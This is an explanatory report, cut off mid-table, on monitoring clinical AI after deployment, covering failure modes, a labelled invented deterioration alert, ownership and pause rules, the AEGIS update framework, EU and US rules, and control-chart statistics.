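# Monitoring AI in clinical practice with statistics, usable screens and mixed review teams

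## What can go wrong with clinical AI after it goes live, and what monitoring involves

Clinical AI is software built on machine learning that informs or carries out part of patient care. It includes prediction models that estimate a patient's risk of some event, image readers that mark suspected findings on scans, and language model systems that write or summarise text, for example to search a record, draft a visit note or reply to a patient's message. Any of these can do well in tests and then fail in clinical use, sometimes long after the hospital introduces it. Monitoring means continually checking for such failures and acting on them.

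Most hospitals in the United States now have AI to monitor. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's technology survey for ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy. They found that 71% of hospitals ran predictive AI inside the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed hospitals had generative AI, the kind that writes text, in their electronic health records in 2024. Tools that listen to a visit and draft the note have also spread quickly. According to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*, researchers found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, a common record system,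 had adopted one by June 2025. The researchers add that most evidence on these tools concerns clinicians' time and sense of burden, and that effects on safety still need study.

### An invented deterioration alert

The running example is a deterioration alert at a hospital. The hospital, the software and the numbers are all invented. The alert reads vital signs and laboratory results, estimates each inpatient's risk of becoming seriously ill, and flags anyone whose risk is above a set threshold. Each month it scores 2,000 patients and flags 200.

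| Invented example, one month | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 1,760 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. PPV is easier to measure because the hospital only needs to follow up the 200 flagged patients. To measure sensitivity, someone also has to find the 40 deteriorations among the 1,800 patients the system did not flag.

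Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Of the 200 patients the alert flagged, 60 deteriorated. An average predicted risk of 30% would match that rate, whereas an average of 45% would mean 90 predicted deteriorations, 50% too many. A badly calibrated model can still rank patients in the right order of risk, an ability that statisticians call discrimination.

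Drift is a change over time that can make a model less accurate. The change may be in the inputs, the patients, clinical practice or the link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the hospital starts sending its sickest patients elsewhere, so that 50 of the 2,000 deteriorate each month instead of 100. If the unchanged software still catches 60% of them and raises false alarms on the same share of stable patients, it flags 30 who deteriorate and about 144 who do not. PPV falls from 30% to 17%.

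### How clinical AI fails after launch

Two scoping reviews from 2026 gather most of what researchers have published on the subject. Both are by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), with much of the same team. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, published in May, covers other reviews, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, published in July, covers primary studies.

Some failures start in the systems that supply the model's data. An image reader depends on rules that route each scan to it, and a prediction model depends on feeds from the laboratory and bedside monitors. In a study included in El Arab and colleagues' July review, Cook and colleagues traced instability to changes in routing, image characteristics and technical architecture, and reported that technical failures made extra work for staff. In such cases, the model may be as good as ever but is getting the wrong input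 or none.

Drift is less obvious. Among the studies in the July review, Rohren and colleagues linked variation in false positives to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artefacts, while Subasri and colleagues found harmful shifts related to changed laboratory assays, admission source, patients' ages and the COVID-19 period. Chi and colleagues showed that calibration could worsen while discrimination stayed fairly stable. The May review by El Arab and colleagues supports this, citing a 2021 systematic review in which calibration failed more often than discrimination. The usual headline measure of accuracy reflects only ranking, so it can look reassuring while the risk figure a nurse reads at the bedside is well off.

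Updates, including repairs, can cause new problems, whether they come from the vendor or the hospital. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, want every deployed system to have a monitoring protocol that checks, among other things, that updates do not degrade performance. El Arab and colleagues, in the May review, relay a warning from radiology that tuning a model to one site may make it worse at another. They also relay a warning that retraining a model on data its own use has already altered may distort its later behaviour.

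A sound system can also be used on the wrong patients. McCradden and colleagues discuss IDx-DR, which examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The evidence for it does not cover its use to detect other eye diseases or its use in people without diabetes. The same problem is common with children, because models built on data from adults may generalise poorly to them.

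A model's effect also depends on how clinicians respond to it. It does little good if they ignore it, and a poor model may do harm if they routinely act on its output. Over-trust is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, and Rohren and colleagues documented one probable case. A model can also improve diagnostic performance overall but lead doctors to change some decisions for the worse, as happened in a study of a language model that helped them read brain MRI scans. El Arab and colleagues class that study as evidence from before launch.

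### Where "sociotechnical" and "algorithmovigilance" come from

A hospital that monitors only the model will miss many of the problems on that list. Researchers in this field therefore describe clinical AI as sociotechnical, meaning that the software, the people, their tools and the organisation form one system, and safety or failure depends on how they work together.

The idea of a socio-technical system comes from coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, dates it to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute in London was studying Britain's newly nationalised mines. Productivity had not kept up with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a new seam where small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. They had low absenteeism,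 few accidents and high productivity, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the industry's usual problems. Trist came to believe that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well people and equipment fit each other. He counted hospitals as "inherently socio-technical".

Sepsis Watch is a hospital system that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Fieldwork by Madeleine Clare Elish, cited by McCradden and colleagues, found that its efficacy relied heavily on nurses whose job was to get care teams to attend to its outputs. If a hospital cut those nursing posts, the system could become less effective even if the model's measured accuracy stayed the same. McCradden and colleagues argue that hospitals should evaluate an "intervention ensemble", meaning the model together with the knowledge, practices and procedures that make it useful,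 and they list monitoring as one element of it.

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, coined the much newer word "algorithmovigilance" while he was president of the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, he recalls that someone at a research network meeting in Portland, Oregon, asked how the field would deal with the unintended consequences of algorithms. He answered that it would need something like pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for adverse effects. Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) repeats the definition from his commentary in *JAMA Network Open*: the methods and activities for the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare".

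Even a late-stage drug trial with thousands of participants is small beside the population that will take the drug, so some harms appear only after sale, and finding them requires tracking patients. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, add that doctors prescribe some drugs widely although nobody fully understands how they work, a situation familiar to users of machine learning. They accept that AI is not a drug. Embí pointed out that AI is harder to monitor because an algorithm's effect varies with how a hospital deploys it, who interacts with it and where it sits in the day's work. *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024) combines drug-style monitoring with attention to this context, describing the monitoring programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center as a "socio-technical system"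 of processes and dashboards.

### From trace to action

Monitoring repairs a failure only if four things happen in order: the failure leaves a trace in something the hospital records, someone sees the trace, someone works out what it means, and someone with authority changes, pauses or withdraws the system. A trace that reaches the monitoring staff is called a signal, whether it comes from a statistic, a case review or a clinician's complaint. Monitoring of the invented alert can fail at any of the four steps, even when every statistic about the alert is correct.

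A failure can leave PPV and sensitivity unchanged, because both count only patients with a score. Suppose laboratory results from one part of the hospital stop reaching the alert, and 200 of 2,000 patients a month go unscored. Among the other 1,800, the alert still flags 180, of whom 54 deteriorate, and misses 36 others who deteriorate. PPV is still 30% and sensitivity is still 60%, but neither includes the about ten unscored patients who deteriorate each month.

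Suppose the hospital also counts how many patients the alert scores. The count drops from 2,000 to 1,800 in the month the feed breaks, but it appears on a dashboard that one analyst used to check every Monday, and she has moved to another job. A control chart, which plots a measure over time with limits for chance variation, could mark the drop clearly, but there might still be nobody checking it.

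A fall in PPV can occur because an alert is working or because it is failing. If PPV falls from 30% to 20%, 40 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 60. Nurses may now be treating flagged patients sooner and preventing 20 deteriorations, which would make the alert a success. Kim and colleagues, in a study that El Arab and colleagues include in the July review, showed that this kind of feedback can make a working model appear to get worse. But the same fall could occur because the laboratory has changed an assay and the alert is flagging the wrong people. The total number of deteriorations in the month would help to separate the two explanations. It would be 80 if the nurses are preventing them and still 100 if the alert is flagging the wrong people, though chance alone changes counts of this size a good deal from month to month. A team that assumes the first explanation without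 checking could leave a broken alert running, but retraining a model that works can also do harm.

The last failure is that the hospital finds the problem but does not act on it. The analyst checks the totals, finds the changed assay and writes a correct report. But the vendor controls the model, the ward managers cannot switch the alert off, and the committee that can has never agreed what would justify doing so. The report goes into the minutes, and the alert keeps flagging the wrong people. El Arab and colleagues describe this situation in the May review, where they note that monitoring may detect deterioration in an institution that has no mechanism for acting on it. Most of the things they list that hospitals may lack are organisational, including defined ownership, a review schedule, escalation thresholds and the authority to intervene.

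### How mature the field is

In a federal survey reported by Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated its accuracy, 74% said they checked it for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after launch. Both 2026 reviews conclude that the published evidence on monitoring is much more limited.

The reviews differ in what they counted. For the July review, El Arab and colleagues counted primary studies and empirically grounded reports. They began with 1,214 database records, removed 586 duplicates, read 153 papers in full and kept 18. Only some of these followed a system in live use. The rest were studies of monitoring methods, robustness before launch, governance and usability, and silent trials, in which the software runs on real patients' data but its outputs do not guide care. The direct evidence came mostly from high-income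 settings and leaned towards radiology. The team found no prospective interventional trials, so nobody has yet shown in that literature that one way of monitoring leads to better outcomes than another.

The May review by El Arab and colleagues counted 25 review publications, each of which may cover dozens of studies or none, so the figure measures how much people have written about the subject. Its most useful number comes from a 2024 scoping review by Andersen and colleagues, who examined 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI and found that nine described methods that had been clinically tested or implemented. Most of the others were opinion papers, simulations and narrative pieces. Three of the 39 dealt with monitoring for fairness between patient groups, and one of those described a method in clinical use. Published guidance has the same gap. Khan and colleagues reviewed 25 implementation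 frameworks and found that 84% covered planning, while 24% covered improvement after deployment.

The two reviews agree, but together they are closer to one finding than to two. They share their first three authors and searched the same four databases up to the same day (28 February 2026). The July review also supports its conclusions with several of the reviews that the May one had counted, including Andersen's and Khan's.

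Hospitals may also monitor more than the literature shows. The July review excluded vendors' documents and hospitals' internal reports, so it could not pick up a programme that runs well but has never appeared in a journal. The 79% in the federal survey also needs some caution because it is self-reported, and a single check soon after launch might have been enough for a hospital to count under "evaluation or monitoring".

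## Writing a monitoring plan that ties each measure to a person and an action

A hospital is less likely to leave a known fault uncorrected if it decides who will act, and how, before the tool goes live. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most of the institutions and research groups it covered monitored their models by ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first remedy was an annual check. A physician at another institution described putting a tool into use and later checking whether it still matched its published performance. Such a check includes a measure, but it has no fixed date, no person responsible for it and no agreed response to the result.

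### The Stanford framework

Stanford Health Care, the health system attached to Stanford University, now uses a framework that supplies the missing parts. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, start from the requirement that people take specific actions when a system does not behave as intended. They divide monitoring into three areas:

- System integrity covers whether the software is running properly. Staff track uptime and runtime errors, and look for unintended effects when someone changes another part of the hospital's IT.
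- Performance covers whether the outputs stay accurate as clinical practice, and therefore the input data, change.
- Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

For each area, the plan specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do. Keyes and colleagues use the same format for prediction models and generative AI.

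A hospital needs to monitor all three areas because a tool can pass in two of them and fail in the third. If the nurses who answer the hypothetical alert moved to other jobs, only an impact measure would show the loss. But deaths and emergency transfers rise and fall for many reasons, so a team that watched only those impact measures might need months to notice a broken laboratory feed.

Keyes and colleagues offer the framework as a template and starting point, with examples from their own academic medical centre. They warn that monitoring takes effort and money that some health systems lack, and that people in a large organisation often disagree about what counts as success. A ward manager may want fewer alarms while the head of intensive care wants fewer late transfers, so the same change in the alert's threshold could satisfy one and worry the other. Such disagreements are much easier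 to settle while writing the plan than just after the measures have changed.

### A plan for the invented alert

The plan below uses the Stanford form for the invented alert, which scores 2,000 patients and flags 200 in a normal month. All the thresholds are also invented. The plan lists job titles, but a real one would name each person and a deputy.

| Area | Measure and normal value | Review | Owner | Action |
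|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of inpatients with a score, by ward (98% or more) | Daily | Interface analyst | Below 95% on any ward: tell the ward the same day, start the fallback workflow there and trace the feed |
| System integrity | Log of changes to the record system, laboratory, bedside monitors and the alert | At each change and a week later | Interface analyst | If the number of flags on affected wards moves by more than a quarter: ask the data scientist to start the checks |
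| Performance | PPV (30%) | Monthly | Data scientist | 20% or lower: start the checks within two working days |
| Performance | Sensitivity (60%) | Quarterly | Data scientist | Below 50%: start the checks and inform the committee that can withdraw the alert |
| Performance | Average predicted risk in flagged patients against the share who deteriorate (both about 30%) | Quarterly | Data scientist | Gap above 10 percentage points: replace the percentage on the ward screen with a plain flag until the vendor recalibrates |
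| Impact | Share of flagged patients whom a nurse or doctor sees within 30 minutes (80%) | Monthly | Lead nurse for deteriorating patients | Below 65%: visit the wards, find out why and change staffing, training or the alert |
| Impact | Emergency transfers to intensive care per 1,000 patients, against the year before the alert | Every six months | Deputy medical director | No improvement after a year: ask the committee to decide whether to retire the alert |

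The review dates depend on how quickly each failure does harm and how much work it takes to find. Counting scored patients every day takes almost no work because software can do it. Sensitivity takes more work to measure than PPV, so the plan allows three months for it. The change log has no fixed review date because each change starts a review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise combines scheduled reviews, such as weekly or monthly ones, with extra reviews after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update.

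Thresholds should allow for chance variation. With 200 flags, chance alone would seldom lower PPV from 30% to 20% or lower, but on a single ward with 10 flags this would happen more than a third of the time. An owner who had to investigate every such ward would soon stop investigating. The plan therefore sets its PPV threshold for the whole hospital, and the owner breaks PPV down by ward during the investigation.

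The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) developed a quick consensus process for choosing measures and piloted it on its AI scribe, a tool that drafts visit notes. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains that staff first collected measures from earlier studies, and that they aimed for an initial set that was feasible to collect or dealt with immediate priorities such as safety, equity and workflow. The invented plan does little to measure equity. A fuller version would split PPV and sensitivity by race, gender, age and language, the groups in the monitoring outline from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). Chance would again be a problem in small groups, so those splits might need a year of data rather than a month.

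Published advice differs on how many owners a tool should have. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that give each model three: a clinical lead who knows the care, a data scientist who can interpret performance, and an IT professional who runs the infrastructure. Duke Health names a clinical owner and a model owner, and DiMe's outline has one named steward. Three people bring more knowledge than one, but each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. The invented plan uses the same mix of skills but gives every row a single owner, so a fall in PPV is the data scientist's job even if the cause turns out to be a nursing matter.

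Software bought from a vendor also needs an internal owner. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) report in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper, that some health systems appoint an IT staff member as the tool's technology owner. They also want hospitals to reassign accountability whenever an owner changes jobs. In the invented hospital, that would have made someone else responsible for the dashboard that nobody checked after its analyst moved on.

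### Listing the tools and sorting them by risk

Seven measures and four owners are a reasonable load for one alert, but would be too much for every tool in a large health system. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses, about a third of which it developed itself. If each of Inova's features took four hours of staff time a month to monitor, the total would be 280 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. After a year of adding 12 features a month, Inova would have 214 features, and monitoring them would take 856 hours a month, or close to six jobs.

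The plan therefore has to account for cost. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, who co-wrote the framework, asked in Scientific American whether AI that improves care is viable if it adds 20% to the cost. IHI judges that most health systems lack the staff and funds to monitor comprehensively, and that evaluating a model against outcomes such as mortality or readmission takes a great deal of time, data integration and analytical skill.

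The usual approach is to spend the most effort where an error would do the most harm. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to review each proposed tool by the likely severity and probability of a safety event. They think simple user feedback and periodic qualitative reviews may be enough for lower-risk tools, while higher-risk tools may need closer oversight. Stanford decides at the outset how much scrutiny a tool needs. Its governance group assesses tools for usefulness, ethics and monitoring needs, but software that transcribes a video meeting does not need the full assessment, as Shah explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*. Mount Sinai has a separate assurance lab that tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards.

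A health system can sort AI tools at intake before it has settled how to monitor them later. Bryan Health, another system that Joyce and colleagues describe, has five groups covering clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality, and data analytics, each with its own 12-question assessment. A central workgroup decides which proposals need all five, but Bryan Health is still defining its criteria for oversight after launch.

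At the hypothetical hospital, the deterioration alert gets the full monitoring plan. A tool that drafts visit notes, which doctors must sign, gets a monthly sample of notes, a button for reporting bad drafts and a check after each update. A meeting transcriber gets an owner and little else. A tool's tier can go out of date when its use changes. If doctors start using a search tool bought for billing to look up allergies, a mistake could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug rather than a delayed invoice. Someone has to notice the new use and move the tool to a higher tier.

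A hospital can only monitor the AI tools it knows it has, so an inventory comes first. Joyce and colleagues call for a central, searchable list in which staff must register every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person. Many health systems also record the vendor, data inputs, version, known risks and monitoring arrangements. Recording the data inputs helps when something changes upstream. For example, if engineers plan to update the bedside monitors, they can search for "breathing rate" to find out which AI tools read it and whom to warn.

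Inova used to keep its inventory in spreadsheets and collect information from vendors in Word documents. It now uses a platform it helped the company Signal 1 develop, and the two have written baseline sets of measures for different types of AI. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, told TechTarget that these cover about 95% of what monitoring a tool typically needs. That estimate comes from a development partner and concerns the work of setting up monitoring, not how many failures the measures catch. The remaining 5% may matter more than its size suggests; for example, a standard set for prediction models would include PPV, but probably not whether a nurse reaches the flagged patient within half an hour. Mount Sinai had been using the platform for about six weeks when TechTarget spoke to it. It plans to compare the platform with its existing assurance process on four very different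 technologies before expanding its use.

### From a signal to a decision

Suppose that in March the invented alert flags 300 patients instead of 200, and 60 of them deteriorate. PPV is 20%, which meets the plan's threshold, so the data scientist has two working days to start the checks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists possible causes for such a signal, including drift, mismatched data, misuse that the interface encourages, and heavy workloads or poor training. She starts with the data feed and works towards the model, because the early checks take the least effort and a fault in the feed can make every later analysis misleading.

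**The data feed.** All 2,000 patients have scores, so no ward has dropped out. A complete feed can still contain wrong values, so she also compares each input with February's. The average breathing rate on two surgical wards has risen from 17 to 22 breaths a minute. Of the 300 flags, 140 came from those wards, and 12 of those 140 patients deteriorated, a PPV of about 9%. On the other wards, 48 of 160 flagged patients deteriorated, which is the usual 30%.

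According to the log, engineers updated the bedside monitors on both surgical wards on 1 March. A hospital changes something nearly every week, so the matching date does not establish the cause.

The surgeons may have begun operating on sicker people, who breathe faster. She compares the patients' ages, types of operation and emergency admissions with earlier months and finds no difference. The two wards had 20 deteriorations, as many as usual.

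Clinical practice might have changed, with nurses taking readings at different times, such as just after patients have walked. The lead nurse visits the wards and learns that the routine is the same. She also counts 20 patients' breaths by hand while a colleague notes what the monitors show. Her average is 17 breaths a minute, and the monitors' average is 22.

To check the model, the data scientist reruns the alert on March's patients with the surgical breathing rates reduced by five breaths a minute. The number of flags drops back to about 200, so the model is working as before, but on incorrect inputs.

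Next, the team grades the fault's severity using the criteria in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which are scale, persistence and clinical impact. The fault affects two wards and has lasted a month. The alert still caught 12 of the 20 deteriorations there, its usual share, so no additional patients went unflagged. But nurses answered 100 needless alarms, and if that continues they may stop hurrying to the real ones. The team grades the fault as moderate, with a risk of becoming serious.

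With a pause rule, staff don't have to debate at this point whether to pause the alert. The hospital requires the senior nurse on duty to pause it on a ward when staff confirm that faulty data are changing patients' scores, or when PPV for a group of wards falls below 10%. Either condition would be enough here. The senior nurse is in the building at night and can pause the alert on two wards while leaving it on in the others, where it works. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to plan before launch how they will pause or disable a tool, and to have a substitute workflow so that care is not disrupted.

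The substitute matters because pausing the alert can also do harm. Staff on these two wards would lose a warning that flags about 12 deteriorating patients a month. In the fallback workflow, nurses calculate a standard early warning score from the vital signs every four hours and call the emergency team if it exceeds an agreed value. They count breaths by hand because the monitors cannot be trusted. The hospital also has to rehearse this workflow occasionally, because nurses who joined after the alert went live may never have calculated the score themselves.

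The technology owner then contacts the vendor of the alert and the maker of the monitors, since either company may know of the same fault at other hospitals. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to set up two-way communication with vendors in advance and to require them to point out version changes that could affect patient safety. The lead nurse files the event in the hospital's incident system.

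The last step is to decide what to change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a critical review, lists reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing a degraded system, according to risk. The options in DiMe's outline range from pausing the system to recalibrating it to retiring it. The invented alert only needs to be restricted until the manufacturer corrects the monitors. The data scientist then replays some recent patients' data, restarts the alert and checks PPV weekly for a month. Retraining would have been a mistake because a model trained on March's data could have learned that fast breathing means little on a surgical ward. Once the monitors were corrected, it would have underestimated the risk of patients who really were short of breath.

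### AEGIS and the decision to update

When the model has to change, someone must decide whether the new version is fit to replace the old one. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, sets out explicit rules for this decision. It appeared as a preprint in March, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it on 13 October 2026, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.

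AEGIS separates the decision whether to release a new version from the decision whether the version already in use is still safe. Staff test every new version on a fixed set of patient records that they never use for training, and they test the version in use on each new batch of data. The table gives the preprint's rules for a model that detects sepsis. For the new version, the rules are checked from the top down. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system correctly does not flag.

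| Result | Version it concerns | Rule in the sepsis test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | New | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | New | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 percentage points below the first approved version |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | New | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
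| Approve | New | None of the above |
| Alarm | In use | On the newest data, sensitivity is below 65% or has dropped by more than a set margin from its result on the fixed records; or more than 90% of the inputs have shifted |

Because the alarm is separate, it can accompany any of the four decisions. An approval with an alarm means that the current model is failing but a sound replacement is ready. A rejection with an alarm is the worst combination, because the current model is failing and no replacement is ready, so the hospital needs its fallback workflow.

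Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on past data. The sepsis data came mainly from 20,336 intensive care patients at one hospital, of whom 4,067 formed the fixed test set. In the first six of 11 rounds, which used ordinary data from that hospital, AEGIS approved every version. The team designed the remaining batches to trigger particular results. Mixing in patients from a second hospital led to conditional approval. The next version's sensitivity fell to 70.2%, compared with 72.3% for the first version, which led to clinical review. Severely distorted inputs raised an alarm, and a clean batch led to approval. For the last round, the team corrupted both the inputs and the recorded diagnoses in 25,000 records. Sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one.

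The test showed that the software can produce every result when its designers supply a batch meant to produce it, but not how often the rules would be right about failures that arise in practice. The preprint describes the work as a proof of concept. The figures are also inconsistent, because AEGIS approved the version in the round with distorted inputs even though a smaller fall in sensitivity had just triggered a clinical review. That version had a sensitivity of 69.7%, 2.6 points below the first approved version. The drift thresholds also leave a gap, because a shift in 80% of inputs is too large for conditional approval and too small for an alarm.

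The tolerance of 1.5 points is also very narrow for the amount of data. About 8.8% of the patients in the first training set had sepsis. If the test set was similar, it held about 360 cases, and the drop that led to clinical review amounted to about eight patients. Afdideh and colleagues consider the test set large enough to compare single figures without confidence intervals, which they recommend for samples below about 500. But the relevant sample for sensitivity is the 360 or so patients with sepsis.

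The second, more natural test used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Afdideh and colleagues scored its overlap with experts' outlines from 0 to 1. They trained it first on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added 1,251 scans taken before surgery. Its score on a fixed set of 200 post-treatment patients rose to 0.742 and then fell to 0.698, while its score on the incoming pre-surgery scans rose above 0.9. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because, in this test, a new version had to do at least as well on the fixed set as the last one released. This rule protects patients like those in the fixed set, but if a hospital had switched to scanning mostly before surgery, the rule would have held back versions that might have suited its new patients better. Somebody has to decide when the fixed set no longer resembles the hospital's patients.

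A hospital that buys its software will rarely make the release decision itself. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree a predetermined change control plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and then make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. Newsbeast notes that AEGIS supports such decisions and has no authority to approve anything. A hospital can still borrow the idea of a fixed local test. The invented hospital could store one month of records with known outcomes and run every vendor update on them before the update reaches the wards. If those records included 100 deteriorations, a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40% would be a clear decline, while a fall to 57% could easily be due to chance.

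### What outside rules require

American hospitals have no single set of rules for monitoring AI. Joyce and colleagues describe oversight as split between several federal agencies, with the FDA regulating AI that counts as a medical device and many administrative and note-writing tools outside its authority. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry-led group, issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance includes ongoing monitoring of quality, and Joyce and colleagues report that it counts unsafe recommendations, degraded performance and near misses as safety events. The Joint Commission has since created a certification in the responsible use of AI. According to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, the certification addresses an organisation's ability to monitor and validate the safety and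 effectiveness of its tools.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers, usually the manufacturers, to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Article 26 will require deployers, which include hospitals, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. A hospital with no rule for pausing a system would find it hard to meet the duty to suspend use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* advises hospitals and providers to divide the monitoring explicitly when they agree the purchase.

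These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission's original proposal set the later date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

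## Running automated statistics and knowing what they miss

Software can calculate most of the measures in a monitoring plan on a schedule and raise an alarm when one changes more than chance would explain. Hospitals have four main checks of this kind. Control charts and calibration tracking compare the AI's output with what later happened to patients, so they have to wait for outcomes. Input drift tests examine the data going into a model, and disagreement checks compare its answers with those of other models, so both can run the same day.

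### Control charts on outcomes

A control chart has a centre line at the measure's normal value and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") away. For a proportion such as PPV, the limits depend on the normal value, p, and the number of cases, n:

lower limit = p − 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The invented alert has a PPV of 30% and raises 200 flags a month, so one standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points and the lower limit is 20.3%. A month with 40 correct flags (20%) falls just below that limit, so the plan starts an investigation at 20%. If the alert is working normally, chance alone would produce a month that bad less than once in 50 years.

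The chart is much less reliable at catching a real fall. Suppose the alert's true PPV drops to 20% and stays there. The monthly figure will vary around 20%, so it will be below the limit in only about half of months. About one time in five, the chart would give no alarm in either of the first two months.

Smaller falls take even longer to detect. If the true PPV drops to 25%, the chart will signal in about 6% of months, an average wait of well over a year. A cumulative sum chart detects such a fall sooner because it adds up small shortfalls. The hospital might expect 60 correct flags a month but count a shortfall only below 55. Each month the software adds how far the count fell below 55 to a running total, or subtracts how far it rose above 55, without letting the total go below zero. If the alarm is set at a total of 20, a lasting fall to 25% would take about five months to detect on average,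 and false alarms would still be decades apart.

Small groups are the hardest to monitor. If 20 of the 200 flags each month concern patients who speak little English, the standard deviation of that group's monthly PPV is 10.2 percentage points and the lower limit is below zero. No monthly fall can then trigger a signal, even if all 20 flags are wrong. Limits based on exact probabilities would at least mark a month with no correct flags, but if the group's PPV fell to 10%, that would happen in only about one month in eight. Pooling a year of data gives 240 flags and a usable limit of 21%, but the hospital could take a year to learn that the alert had stopped working for these patients.

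### Tracking calibration

To track calibration, software sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and, once outcomes are known, compares the average prediction in each band with the share who deteriorated. The plan for the invented alert makes only one such comparison, for all flagged patients together, and it would show nothing wrong in the following quarter.

| Flagged patients, one quarter | Patients | Average predicted risk | Expected to deteriorate | Deteriorated |
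|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 360 | 20% | 72 | 100 |
| Higher band | 240 | 45% | 108 | 80 |
| All flagged | 600 | 30% | 180 | 180 |

The overall prediction is exactly right and PPV is still 30%. But the real risk is 33% in the higher band and 28% in the lower band, so the alert barely separates the two groups. This is unlikely to be chance, because both counts are off by 28 patients and the standard deviation in each band is less than eight. A nurse who used the percentages to decide whom to see first would get very little help from them.

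Some teams instead track the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A single figure is convenient, but ranking and calibration both affect it, so someone still has to look at the bands to find out what changed.

### Late outcomes and outcomes that treatment changes

A patient's deterioration on a ward usually becomes obvious within days, but other outcomes take longer. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days and a fault begins on 1 March, the hospital will not know the outcome for patients discharged on 31 March until 30 April. The first complete monthly figure to reflect the fault therefore arrives two months after the fault began. Some outcomes never enter the record in a usable form, so staff have to judge a sample of cases themselves.

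Another problem arises when the AI changes the outcome it predicts. If nurses treat flagged patients early, fewer of them deteriorate, so PPV falls. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) calls these treatments "confounding medical interventions" and gives the sepsis warning system TREWS as an example. TREWS estimates the risk that a patient will develop septic shock with standard care and no additional intervention. Once doctors intervene, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

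Calculating PPV only for flagged patients who did not get early treatment can underestimate it, because nurses tend to treat the sickest first, which leaves a healthier group untreated. If nurses treat half of the 200 flagged patients early, the PPV for the other 100 would probably be lower than the PPV for all 200 if none had been treated early.

| Flagged patients, one month | Number | Risk without early treatment | Treated early | Not treated early | Deteriorated without early treatment |
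|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 80 | 45% | 60 | 20 | 9 |
| Lower risk | 120 | 20% | 40 | 80 | 16 |
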